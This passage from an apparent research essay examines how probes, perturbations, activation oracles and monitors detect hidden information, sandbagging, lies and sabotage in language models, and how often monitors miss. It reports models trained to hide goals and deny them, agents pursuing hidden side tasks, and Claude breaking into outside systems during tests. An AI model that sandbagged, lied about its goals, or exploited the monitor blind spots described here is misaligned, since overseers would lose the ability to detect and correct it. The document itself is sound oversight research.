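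Leading models are much larger than any of these, so they may well store more in advance. But even a model that plans may store its plan at an earlier word than the one a probe reads. Much of the text may also not exist in any form until shortly before the model writes it.

### A secret number that was never chosen

In all these cases the model had the information, or could work it out from what it had. But when a model is asked to think of a secret number, the number may never exist. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked whether it was a particular number, and ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. If a model settles on one number in each trial and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. For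 11 models the total was below 0.05, so those models almost always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about. DeepSeek-R1's total was 0.640.

A total near 1 doesn't prove that the model chose a number either. For one version of GPT-4o, the total was 1.085 with ten possible numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

In the second experiment, a model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of trials, and GPT-4o Mini did so in all of them. When Huang and colleagues named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials. Most of its failures can therefore be explained without a missing memory, which casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' view that the lack of a stored object is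 the main cause.

The third experiment used a mathematical magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers, then follow instructions to duplicate, move and discard them until one was left. If it did this correctly, the last number would match one it had set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the two numbers matched in 0% to 26% of trials, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials when it reasoned in writing. But it could have invented four numbers at the end and worked through the instructions in writing, so its success doesn't show that it had chosen any at the start.

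Newer models fail similar tests. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families choose a word for a game of Hangman. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked about a different word that fitted the clues. In 2% to 12% of games, the models confirmed only the word they had revealed. When the system kept their private reasoning between turns, the rate rose to 82% to 98%.

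In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in which it had to think of a five-digit number and score guesses. It contradicted itself in every game, between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, and it then rejected 73685.

A language model cannot retain a randomly chosen number without writing it down because, as Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the text so far fixes the model's internal state, and randomness enters only when the model samples its next token. Suppose 100 conversations are word for word the same through the user's request for the number, and the model then answers "7" in 60 of them and "3" in 40. Before the answer, the activations and the cache were the same in all 100. They had zero mutual information with the number named in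 any particular conversation, so no decoder could have done better than always guessing 7.

This is much stronger evidence of absence than a failed probe, because it doesn't depend on the quality of any decoder. But it rules out only a choice that varies between identical conversations. A model could settle on 7 every time it reads the request, and its cache could then hold that choice. Kocakir and Ugurdag therefore go too far when they conclude that an unwritten decision leaves no trace in the hardware. The version of GPT-4o with a total of 1.085 did lean towards 7, saying yes to it in 60.5% of trials, and in 89.5% when the researchers made its sampling almost deterministic.

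### What questions can reveal that a decoder cannot

A decoder's null result applies only to the activations it reads and the form of encoding it can detect, but a behavioural test can detect information wherever the model stores it. For example, if a model has already chosen a number, its answers to questions about that number should be consistent whether the number is in the cache, the weights or private notes. Contradictory answers therefore make it less likely that a probe failed only because the number was stored somewhere else.

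A player can, however, give consistent answers without having chosen a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated such a player, whose every answer fit at least one number that earlier answers had not ruled out. Opponents needed an average of 5.92 guesses to win, the same as against a player who had chosen a number.

Inconsistent or wrong answers are also weak evidence that a model lacks the information. The number-guessing test relies on the model answering honestly, but a model could represent 7 and still deny it, perhaps because most guesses in such games are wrong. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found failures of this kind in a simpler task. They gave models a value such as "apple" for one name, then filler text, then a different value for another name, and asked for the first value. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong value after 256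 tokens of filler, a linear probe on its final layer still identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the model got none of 400 questions right, but it got 399 right when the researchers repeated the value closer to the question.

A model may also represent something that its output doesn't reflect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to think about a particular word while writing an unrelated sentence. All of them represented the word internally, but in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the representation faded to baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what they wrote. Someone who examined only the sentence, or only the final layer's activations, would have missed a word that was detectable in earlier layers.

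## Perturbing language models to bring out stored information

In the EEG experiments, a fixed flash made it possible to read some remembered items that a decoder had missed in the ongoing voltages. To do the same with a language model, an experimenter would run it on many prompts that differ in a hidden variable, such as a secret word, and check that a decoder can't read the variable at some layer and position. They would then apply one fixed disturbance to every run, either a vector added to the activations or a few extra tokens, and train a new decoder on the activations that follow. The disturbance must have nothing to do with the variable. The experimenter would also have to try decoding the variable from the same later activations in undisturbed runs, because the model's later layers might have made it readable without the disturbance.

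No published study appears to have applied this full protocol to a language model, but several methods come close to parts of it.

### A small network that needs a push

Suppose a layer stores two signs, h₁ and h₂, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a third activation, h₃, that is always 0. The next layer has two ReLU units:

A = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2)

B = ReLU(−h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 2)

Because h₃ never varies, a linear probe on the three activations has an AUROC of 0.5 for whether the signs of h₁ and h₂ match, as in the earlier exclusive-or example. A probe on the two units does no better, because both always output 0. If the experimenter adds 2 to h₃ on every run, the sum of the two units becomes |h₁ + h₂|, which a linear probe can use to tell whether the signs match.

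| h₁ | h₂ | Match? | A + B, no push | A + B, push of 2 | A + B, push of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The result depends on the strength and sign of the push. With a push of 4, neither unit's input falls below zero, so the ReLUs don't cut anything off. The layer then only adds and subtracts, and the probe's accuracy returns to chance. A negative push leaves both units at 0.

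Like a ping, the push contains no information about the hidden variable, but the network had not compared the signs until the push made it do so. This is a mild case of the main objection to perturbation experiments: a disturbance, such as a steering vector, can create what it seems to reveal. The objection matters little in a memory experiment, because people's answers show that they had remembered the item. It matters more for the coding assistant, because a disturbance might make the assistant compare the test log with its report for the first time, after it had already written the report. A disturbance that carries its own information can even supply the answer.

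A small nonlinear decoder could read the match from h₁ and h₂ without perturbing the network. Perturbation is therefore most useful when the network's own weights decode the variable better than any decoder an experimenter can train, or when the information is in the cache or the weights.

### Fixed text as the disturbance

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) has the design closest to a ping. Xiang gave models pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, in language or in their whole content, and followed both prompts with the same human-written passage. Any difference in activations between the two runs during the passage must come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, this difference shrank roughly as *t*^(−α), where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7. With α at 0.6, the difference after 1,024 tokens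 is about a twelfth of the difference after 16.

The variation between passages stayed about the same, so the prompt became harder to decode. An experimenter who perturbs a model with text should therefore look for the response within the first few tokens. The prompt is still in the cache after the response fades, so a faded response doesn't mean that the model has lost it. Xiang measured how the prompt's trace fades but did not test whether the passage made any previously unreadable information readable.

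Follow-up questions are a more targeted kind of fixed text. Hollinsworth and colleagues append "Did you respond truthfully?", which names the variable without revealing the answer, so it is a cue rather than a ping. The choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on their smallest Qwen3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on models with at least nine billion parameters.

As with brain recordings, a decoder may need new training on the responses. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) asked a Mistral model "Was your last response deceptive?" and filled in the answer "No". Across four kinds of lie and two layers, a probe trained on other data had an average AUROC of 0.41, while new probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The new probes may have learned other differences between the honest and deceptive examples. To show that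 the question brought out the lie, researchers would also need to run the same test on activations from before the question.

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked the model questions unrelated to the suspected lie and trained a classifier on its answers. This is closer to an uninformative ping, although the classifier uses the model's text rather than its activations.

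*Future Lens* (2023) patches one activation from an original run into a fixed prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", that would not normally lead to "New York City". If the model then continues with "New York City", the fixed prompt and the model's later layers have together acted as a stronger decoder.

### Noise that restores withheld ability

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. To detect it, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise, which has no content, to models' weights. They reasoned that the noise should rarely raise an honest model's score much, but might disrupt whatever lowers a sandbagging model's score before it damages the underlying ability.

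Researchers added normally distributed random numbers to the weights, raising the standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps, and repeated this with five random seeds. They then divided the best score of any noisy version by the score without noise. On science questions, this ratio was 2.44 for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model when it was told to answer wrongly, and 1.07 when it was told to answer well.

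In a less artificial test, Mistral Large encountered a note warning that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, despite instructions to do its best. Two versions with added noise solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note's incentives. When the note instead warned against doing badly, the improvement ratio from adding noise was only 1.075.

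The ratio can exaggerate how much ability the noise recovers. For Phi-3-medium on the science questions it was 10.3, so the score without noise must have been below 10%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so noise could have more than doubled the score just by making the model's answers random. Guessing is a poor explanation for the gain on the mathematics problems, which were not multiple choice. Selecting the best of about 500 noisy versions is also a poor explanation, because that choice can add at most nine bits of information about the correct answers. The ability to solve those problems was therefore almost certainly in the model already.

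Later results were weaker. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. After the contest, the researchers added noise to the two models they now knew were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to identify sandbagging. Noise also raised some scores when the prompt contained the password, so an improvement could mean that a model was underperforming for a reason other than sandbagging.

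Noise injection adds no content, but unlike an impulse in neuroscience, it changes the network for the whole test. The evidence of stored information is also different, because it is a better score rather than a variable decoded from the network's response.

### Secrets trained into models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while refusing to reveal it, in order to compare ways of extracting hidden information. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another behaved as if it knew the user's gender, and a third followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret.

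Adding random noise to the activations helped only slightly when the prompts asked for the secret directly. The small gain came mainly because the disturbed models wrote less coherent text that sometimes contained clues. Prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", worked much better. It let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time for gender and the coded instructions, but it was less effective for the secret word.

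Prefilling steers the model toward a topic without supplying the secret, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model had the information. When the secret is a gender, a model that always gave the same answer would be right half the time by luck. But Cywiński and colleagues averaged the results over models trained on each gender, so a fixed answer could not have produced a success rate above 90%.

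Cywiński and colleagues also tried to read the secrets from activations, for example with the logit lens. This helped the auditor when the models were answering ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint. The same readings from the original models, without the secret training, helped only with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. Reading activations worked less well when the prompt asked for the secret directly. The researchers explain that a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, so the secret is active in only some refusals. Asking for a hint is therefore a better cue, because the model needs the secret to give one.

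The training data also affected how easy the secrets were to read. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models for the secret word and gender were trained on narrow datasets without unrelated conversations. This biased their activations towards the secret and made it unrealistically easy to read. A method that works on such models could easily miss a secret that a model acquired in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this artificial training by using Chinese models that already censor certain topics.

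### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a question with placeholder tokens and add the other model's activations at those positions, after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, *v* is the activation under examination, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales *v* to the length of h without changing its direction. The oracle's training included about a million examples, such as questions about system prompts and exercises in predicting nearby words. The oracle named the secret word in Cywiński and colleagues' models 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. For the coded instructions, the figures were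 59% and 52%.

Because the method perturbs only the oracle, it is a stronger decoder rather than a ping of the model under examination. The oracle can also produce an answer that was never in the activations, because it has its own knowledge and can often infer the surrounding text.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested this with 54 pieces of neutral text, such as "No, because it's a". Each piece appeared in solutions to both a complete problem and one with missing information, so the tokens were the same but the model's state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 cases and never identified what was missing. In another test, they asked the oracle about topics that Qwen models censor. It revealed censored facts more readily when it received no activations. The oracle had been trained from a copy of Qwen,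 and that training had apparently weakened the censorship.

Running the oracle without activations should therefore be a standard control. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) made a similar comparison and found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations gave no information beyond what the describing model could get from the original input.

An oracle's failures need checking too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports a task on which the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were only 50% accurate, because it tended to answer "No". The relative scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" distinguished the right answers better, with an AUROC of 0.83. The paper's own oracle, which used better training conversations, activations from several layers and other changes, scored 0.435 on a new benchmark, compared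 with 0.244 for the original recipe (zero is chance), but it still often invented details.

Researchers can filter out some of these inventions. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the responses agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026) reports that asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help. Having the oracle score each possible answer works better when the answers are known in advance.

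Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* check descriptions of activations during training. One copy of Claude describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A vague description should produce a poor reconstruction. But a false detail might change the reconstruction very little, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every claim in the description is true.

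### Telling revealed information from created information

An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a cue revealed stored information or created it. They examined a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny having that goal. Their probe distinguished its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour.

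The example may have reactivated something the model learned in training, or it may have given the model its first clear evidence that it had the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal before seeing the example, in which case the probe had not missed a lie. Showing the same example to an otherwise identical model without the training would help separate the two explanations. If that model's denials then also looked like lies to the probe, the example alone would be enough to produce the signal.

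For disturbances added to activations, the corresponding control is to push equally hard in other directions. *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) compared pushes along one direction, which affected how much a model repeated itself, with pushes along four perpendicular directions. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and sampling temperature, the change in repetition correlated at 0.842 with the model's later position along the first direction, but at only 0.199 with the immediate change in position. A perpendicular push can therefore later move the model along the direction of interest, so an experimenter has to measure the response rather than assume that a push has only its intended effect.

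Perturbing a model to reveal a secret requires two controls. One applies random perturbations of the same size to test whether the chosen direction matters. If they make the secret just as readable, the direction is not special, but the secret may still be real. The other applies the chosen perturbation to a model that never learned the secret, to test whether the perturbation reveals stored information. If the same "secret" appears there, the perturbation probably created it.

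### What a failed perturbation shows

Like other failed interventions, a failed perturbation is evidence only about the site and strength tested, and the result also depends on the decoder. In the small network above, a push of 2 succeeds but a push of 4 fails, although the stored signs are the same. Noise also failed to expose most of the secrets in Cywiński and colleagues' models, even though prefilling showed that the secrets were there.

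Taylor and colleagues had an even clearer positive control, a password that proved their sandbagging models had the ability, yet noise often recovered little of it. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance on the demonstrated task in every sandbagging model. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better for recovering ability than for proving that a model had been hiding it.

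Success rates on planted secrets indicate how strongly a failure to find a secret suggests that there is none. If an oracle names a secret word 21% of the time when there is one, and never names it otherwise, its failure multiplies the odds that there is no secret by only about 1.3 (1/0.79). A method that succeeded 90% of the time would multiply them by 10 under the same assumption. The factor of 10 would apply to an undeclared goal in a new model only if that goal were as easy to bring out as the planted secrets.

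## How often monitors miss, and what their silence is worth

Monitors for AI agents need measured success rates like those for methods of finding planted secrets, and several teams have now published them. The most encouraging figures come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probes caught more sabotage by agents than language models did by reading the transcripts.

### Probes that outperform text monitors

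SHADE-Arena and BashArena are sets of tasks in which an agent does ordinary work with software tools. In some runs, Hollinsworth and colleagues also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. A language model marked the step where the agent started the side task. That step and all later ones counted as positive cases, while earlier steps and all steps in honest runs counted as negative cases.

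The best AUROC for a probe was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, only slightly above the best for a text monitor (0.977 and 0.976). The difference was much larger at a false positive rate of 1% per step. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's detection rate for side-task steps was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. The best probe also beat that monitor on the largest models from two other families.

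This is a strong result, because the probes worked on agents using tools despite being trained mostly on artificial conversations, and they needed far less compute to run than a second language model. But the comparison favoured the probes, because the text monitors could not read the agent's system prompt or its reasoning. The probes read activations from the agent itself, which may have carried traces of the order to pursue the side task. A text monitor that could read the reasoning might have done better. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning out because they expect it to become a less reliable guide to what future models are doing.

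A monitor's per-step sensitivity also doesn't determine how many saboteurs it catches. Suppose it flags 50% of side-task steps and each saboteur takes five such steps. If the misses are independent, the monitor catches 97% of saboteurs at least once. If it flags every side-task step by half the saboteurs and none by the rest, it catches 50%.

### Strict thresholds and long tasks

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* missed most cases at a 1% false positive rate but did much better at looser thresholds. The study also tested an alarm that went off if any of three probes, one each for false claims, concealed facts and evasive wording, crossed its threshold.

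| False positive rate per honest turn | Falsified runs caught | Runs with any deception caught, combined probes | Chance of a false alarm in 16 honest turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% | 56% |

The last column assumes false alarms are independent and uses the average run length of 16 turns. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so fewer runs would be affected. Even so, an operator who wanted to catch every falsified report would have to review a large share of the honest runs.

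The sensitivities are also imprecise because the test had only 37 falsified runs. Catching 7 of them is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 10% to 34%, and catching all 37 is compatible with missing up to about 8% of falsified runs.

The researchers replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed GLM's activations instead of those of the Gemini agents that wrote the reports. The probes could therefore detect only what GLM could work out from the text, so a negative result is no evidence about anything that Gemini represented but didn't write down.

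### Behaviour that leaves no evidence in the text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sandbagging, bias, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text from the ordinary tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, compared with 0.89. An AUROC of 0.51 is close to chance, so a negative result from the sandbagging probe is almost no evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. But there may have been nothing for the probe to find, because training may have taught the model to give worse answers without representing them as worse.

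Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success without textual evidence. They tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and removed the written reasoning so that true and false denials looked alike. Their probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others. The lowest score was on the model discussed earlier that underperforms at mathematics. An earlier team had found probes ineffective on seven of these eight models, so larger training sets and probes that combine many layers and tokens seem to recover information that simpler probes miss. Both studies had their lowest scores on sandbagging.

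On the same eight models, however, a much simpler self-report method did about as well. It asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying a lie. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the highest-capacity probe.

One of the eight models shows how misleading a probe's silence can be. It steered enterprise customers who asked about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied doing so. It behaved like the original model with users on the free tier. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users.

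Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag a lie. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would get no warning from the probe and might approve a model that misleads paying customers.

### Monitors in use

The probes that developers have built for production are mainly meant to detect misuse by people. Examples include Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and, as Hollinsworth and colleagues also note, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a defence against prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Anthropic probe combines several layers and scores text as it streams. Good positive controls are easier to make for misuse than for lying, because testers can write as many harmful requests as they need. High sensitivity to such requests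 is weak evidence that a probe would detect a model's own deception.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. They propose claims that a developer should have to support, starting with coverage (the monitors run wherever agents do), capability (they would detect a rogue agent if there were one) and trust (there is good reason to trust them).

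Coverage can fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage of known types of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a search of past transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Judging transcripts more accurately could not have revealed the fourth incident, because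 the scan never received its transcript.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Those four served as positive controls, but they are a weak test, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence that the search would find other kinds of incidents.

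### Bayes' rule for a silent monitor

Bayes' rule combines a monitor's error rates with how likely the target was to begin with:

P(present | silent) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the target is present before anyone consults the monitor, *s* is the monitor's sensitivity and *f* is its false positive rate. The numerator is the probability that the target is present and the monitor misses it. The denominator is the numerator plus the probability that the target is absent and the monitor correctly stays silent.

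Suppose one of the coding assistant's reports in ten is knowingly false and the monitor has a 1% false positive rate. The reports on which it stays silent then have these chances of being false:

| Sensitivity | Bayes factor for absence | Chance that a silent report is false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.9 | 1.1% |
| 45% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 10% |

In the last row, the monitor flags false and honest reports equally often, so a report is just as likely to be false after the monitor fails to flag it as before. This was true of the probe on the Bird Labs model with free users, where it flagged 2% of each. The false positive rate matters much less than sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 90%, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% increases the chance that an unflagged report is false only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

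When a monitor raises no alarm, a low remaining chance of deception may be due more to the low starting probability than to the monitor. *AgentDecept* put nine models under various kinds of pressure, and a language model judged 1.7% of the runs by GPT-6 Astra deceptive, compared with 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the monitor with 45% sensitivity raised no alarm, the chance of deception would be 1.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 15.5% for Gemini. An operator who saw only the 1.0% could easily credit the monitor, although the figure is low mostly because GPT-6 Astra was rarely deceptive to begin with.

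A threshold that works well for raising alarms can work poorly for clearing runs. Suppose again that 10% of runs contain a false report, and that false alarms from the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* are independent over 16 turns. If the probe raises no alarm during a run, the chance that the run contains a false report falls only to 9.6% at the 1% threshold and to 6.2% at the 2% threshold. At the 5% threshold it falls to about 2%, even if the true sensitivity is 92% rather than the measured 100%, but more than half of the honest runs would set off an alarm. An operator could therefore use a strict threshold to decide which runs to stop immediately and a loose one to decide which runs need no further checks.

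### Monitors that share a blind spot

Adding monitors helps only if they miss different cases. Suppose three monitors each have a sensitivity of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 10% of reports are false. If their errors are independent, all three miss a false report 17% of the time (0.55³), and when none of them flags a report, the chance that it is false falls from 10% to 1.9%.

Now suppose that half of the false reports leave some evidence in the text and half leave none. Each monitor catches 90% of the reports with textual evidence and none of the others, so its overall sensitivity is still 45%. The three monitors together now miss 50% of false reports. If none of them flags a report, the chance that it is false is 5.4%, compared with 5.8% for one monitor alone. Adding more monitors of this kind could not bring the chance below 5.3%.

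Each monitor has a sensitivity of 45% in both situations, so separately published sensitivities can't show which situation applies. Finding out requires running all the monitors on the same positive cases and counting the cases they all miss.

Monitors can share a blind spot for many reasons. Probes with different designs can inherit the same mistake from their training labels, as with the probes that learned to track the answer a task called for instead of the truth. A monitor built from the agent it watches may share the agent's gaps in knowledge. Repeated readings by one monitor can also share a blind spot. A probe that can't detect an agent's plan at one step probably can't detect it at the next, so fifty steps without a detection may be only slightly stronger evidence that there is no plan than one step.

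Probes are useful partly because their blind spots can differ from those of text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with politically sensitive questions that Chinese models are known to answer falsely. They imagined an operator whose only text monitors were also Chinese models, which would not flag the false answers. The probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

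### From staged cases to real ones

Bayes' rule needs the monitor's sensitivity to the cases that matter, and nobody has a large collection of those. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the agents sabotaged their tasks because researchers told them to. An agent that adopted a harmful aim during training might have no such instruction in its context. The probes' training data were also very different from ordinary use. Researchers built 76% of the transcripts by adding questions to existing datasets, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contained any reasoning.

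Real cases have a different problem, because they include only the ones somebody found. Suppose half of an assistant's false reports are obvious and half are subtle, and a monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Its true sensitivity is 50%, but it will appear to be 90% if the developer's collection of known false reports contains only obvious ones. If one report in ten is false, the developer will believe that 1.1% of the reports the monitor doesn't flag are false, when the true figure is 5.3%.

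A monitor's sensitivity can also change when the model is trained further, because the new weights can change what a direction in the activations means. A developer therefore needs to measure sensitivity again on each new version. A monitor's silence is even weaker evidence when the model is under pressure to avoid being flagged. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

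### What makes a negative reading informative

A useful negative claim names the variable and where the monitor looks for it. "The assistant is not deceptive" is too broad for any probe to test. A narrower claim would be that when this version of the assistant reports test results, the activations in six stated layers contain no readable sign, at any token of the report, that it is denying a failure in the log. Researchers can stage such a denial and check whether their probes detect it. The narrower wording also avoids the common overstatement that the absence of a lie in the activations rules out a hidden goal in the weights.

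The positive controls should come from the same assistant, using the same tools, on tasks of the same length. The best controls are false reports that the assistant wrote without being told to lie. If these are scarce, researchers can create false reports by several methods, hold back all the examples made by one method, and test the probe on those. If its sensitivity is much lower on the held-back examples, the probe might also fail on real ones.

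The number of controls limits how high a sensitivity a developer can claim. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent controls, a sensitivity *s* below 0.05^(1/*n*) would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Supporting a sensitivity of at least 95% therefore takes 59 controls without a miss, and supporting 99% takes 299. A developer with only five known incidents can support about 55%, even if the monitor catches all five.

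Different kinds of decoder rule out different explanations for a failure to decode. On Kimi K3, linear probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.89 in SHADE-Arena, and small nonlinear networks reading the same token had 0.94. Probes that combined information across tokens and layers reached 0.98. A team that had tried only the linear probes would have underestimated how much information could be decoded from the activations.

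Control tasks with random labels guard against false successes. Interpreting a null result also requires a task where the decoder should succeed. Researchers can train the decoder on a variable known to be in the activations, using the same number of examples. If it learns that variable but not the one of interest, too little training data becomes a less likely explanation. The activations may still encode the variable of interest in a more complicated form.

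A causal test has to use the positive controls, where there is a trace to change. Researchers can remove everything the probes read in the assistant's activations and check whether it still writes false reports. If it does, the lies don't depend on that trace, and the assistant might lie on another occasion without producing it, so a probe with high sensitivity on the controls could still be a poor guide to new cases. If the false reports stop and the assistant otherwise works normally, the trace is more likely to be part of how it produces them. A run with random directions removed again controls for general damage.

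The claim should also include the weakest trace the monitor can detect. A monitor that finds nothing rules out only traces strong enough for it to detect, as with the EEG experiments that had low statistical power. To measure this limit, researchers can take the difference between activations for false and honest reports and add it to the activations from new honest runs at decreasing strength. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of runs at full strength, 60% at half strength and 5% at a tenth. When it doesn't flag a run, that is strong evidence against a full-strength trace, moderate evidence against a half-strength one, and almost no evidence against the weakest. A natural weak trace might not look like a scaled-down strong one, so the monitor may be less sensitive to natural traces than this test suggests.

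Finally, the number of alarms is itself a check on the monitor. With a 1% false positive rate, 10,000 honest reports should produce about 100 false alarms. If there are none at all, the monitor is probably disconnected or badly calibrated. When there are more than expected, the excess gives an estimate of how common the target is:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *r* is the share of all reports that the monitor flags. If it flags 1.5%, with a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimated share of false reports is about 0.6%. With a sensitivity of 45%, the estimate rises to about 1.1%. The estimate is fragile when false reports are rare. If the true false positive rate were 1.5%, false alarms would explain every flag. When sensitivity equals the false positive rate, the formula divides by zero, because the monitor's flags then carry no information about how common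 false reports are.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July 2026, makes a much broader negative claim, arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The previous report had rated the risk "very low". The new report's evidence about monitoring covers automated reviews of past activity, tests of those reviews, checks of code, isolated test environments and classifiers that block actions, so activation probes are at most one part of the case.

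One step in the argument is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that the models probably don't have undiscovered dangerous aims that operate across many situations. Four lines of evidence support this step: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training that the current models received, and an assessment of those models' behaviour. Each alone supports only a weaker conclusion, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

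Combining the four lines of evidence into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. Suppose the starting probability is 10% and each line of evidence favours absence by a factor of 2. If all four are independent, the probability falls to 0.7%. If they share one flaw, such as models recognising tests and behaving well in them, the combined factor could be as low as 2, which leaves 5.3%. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The Bird Labs model is a small example of such misalignment.

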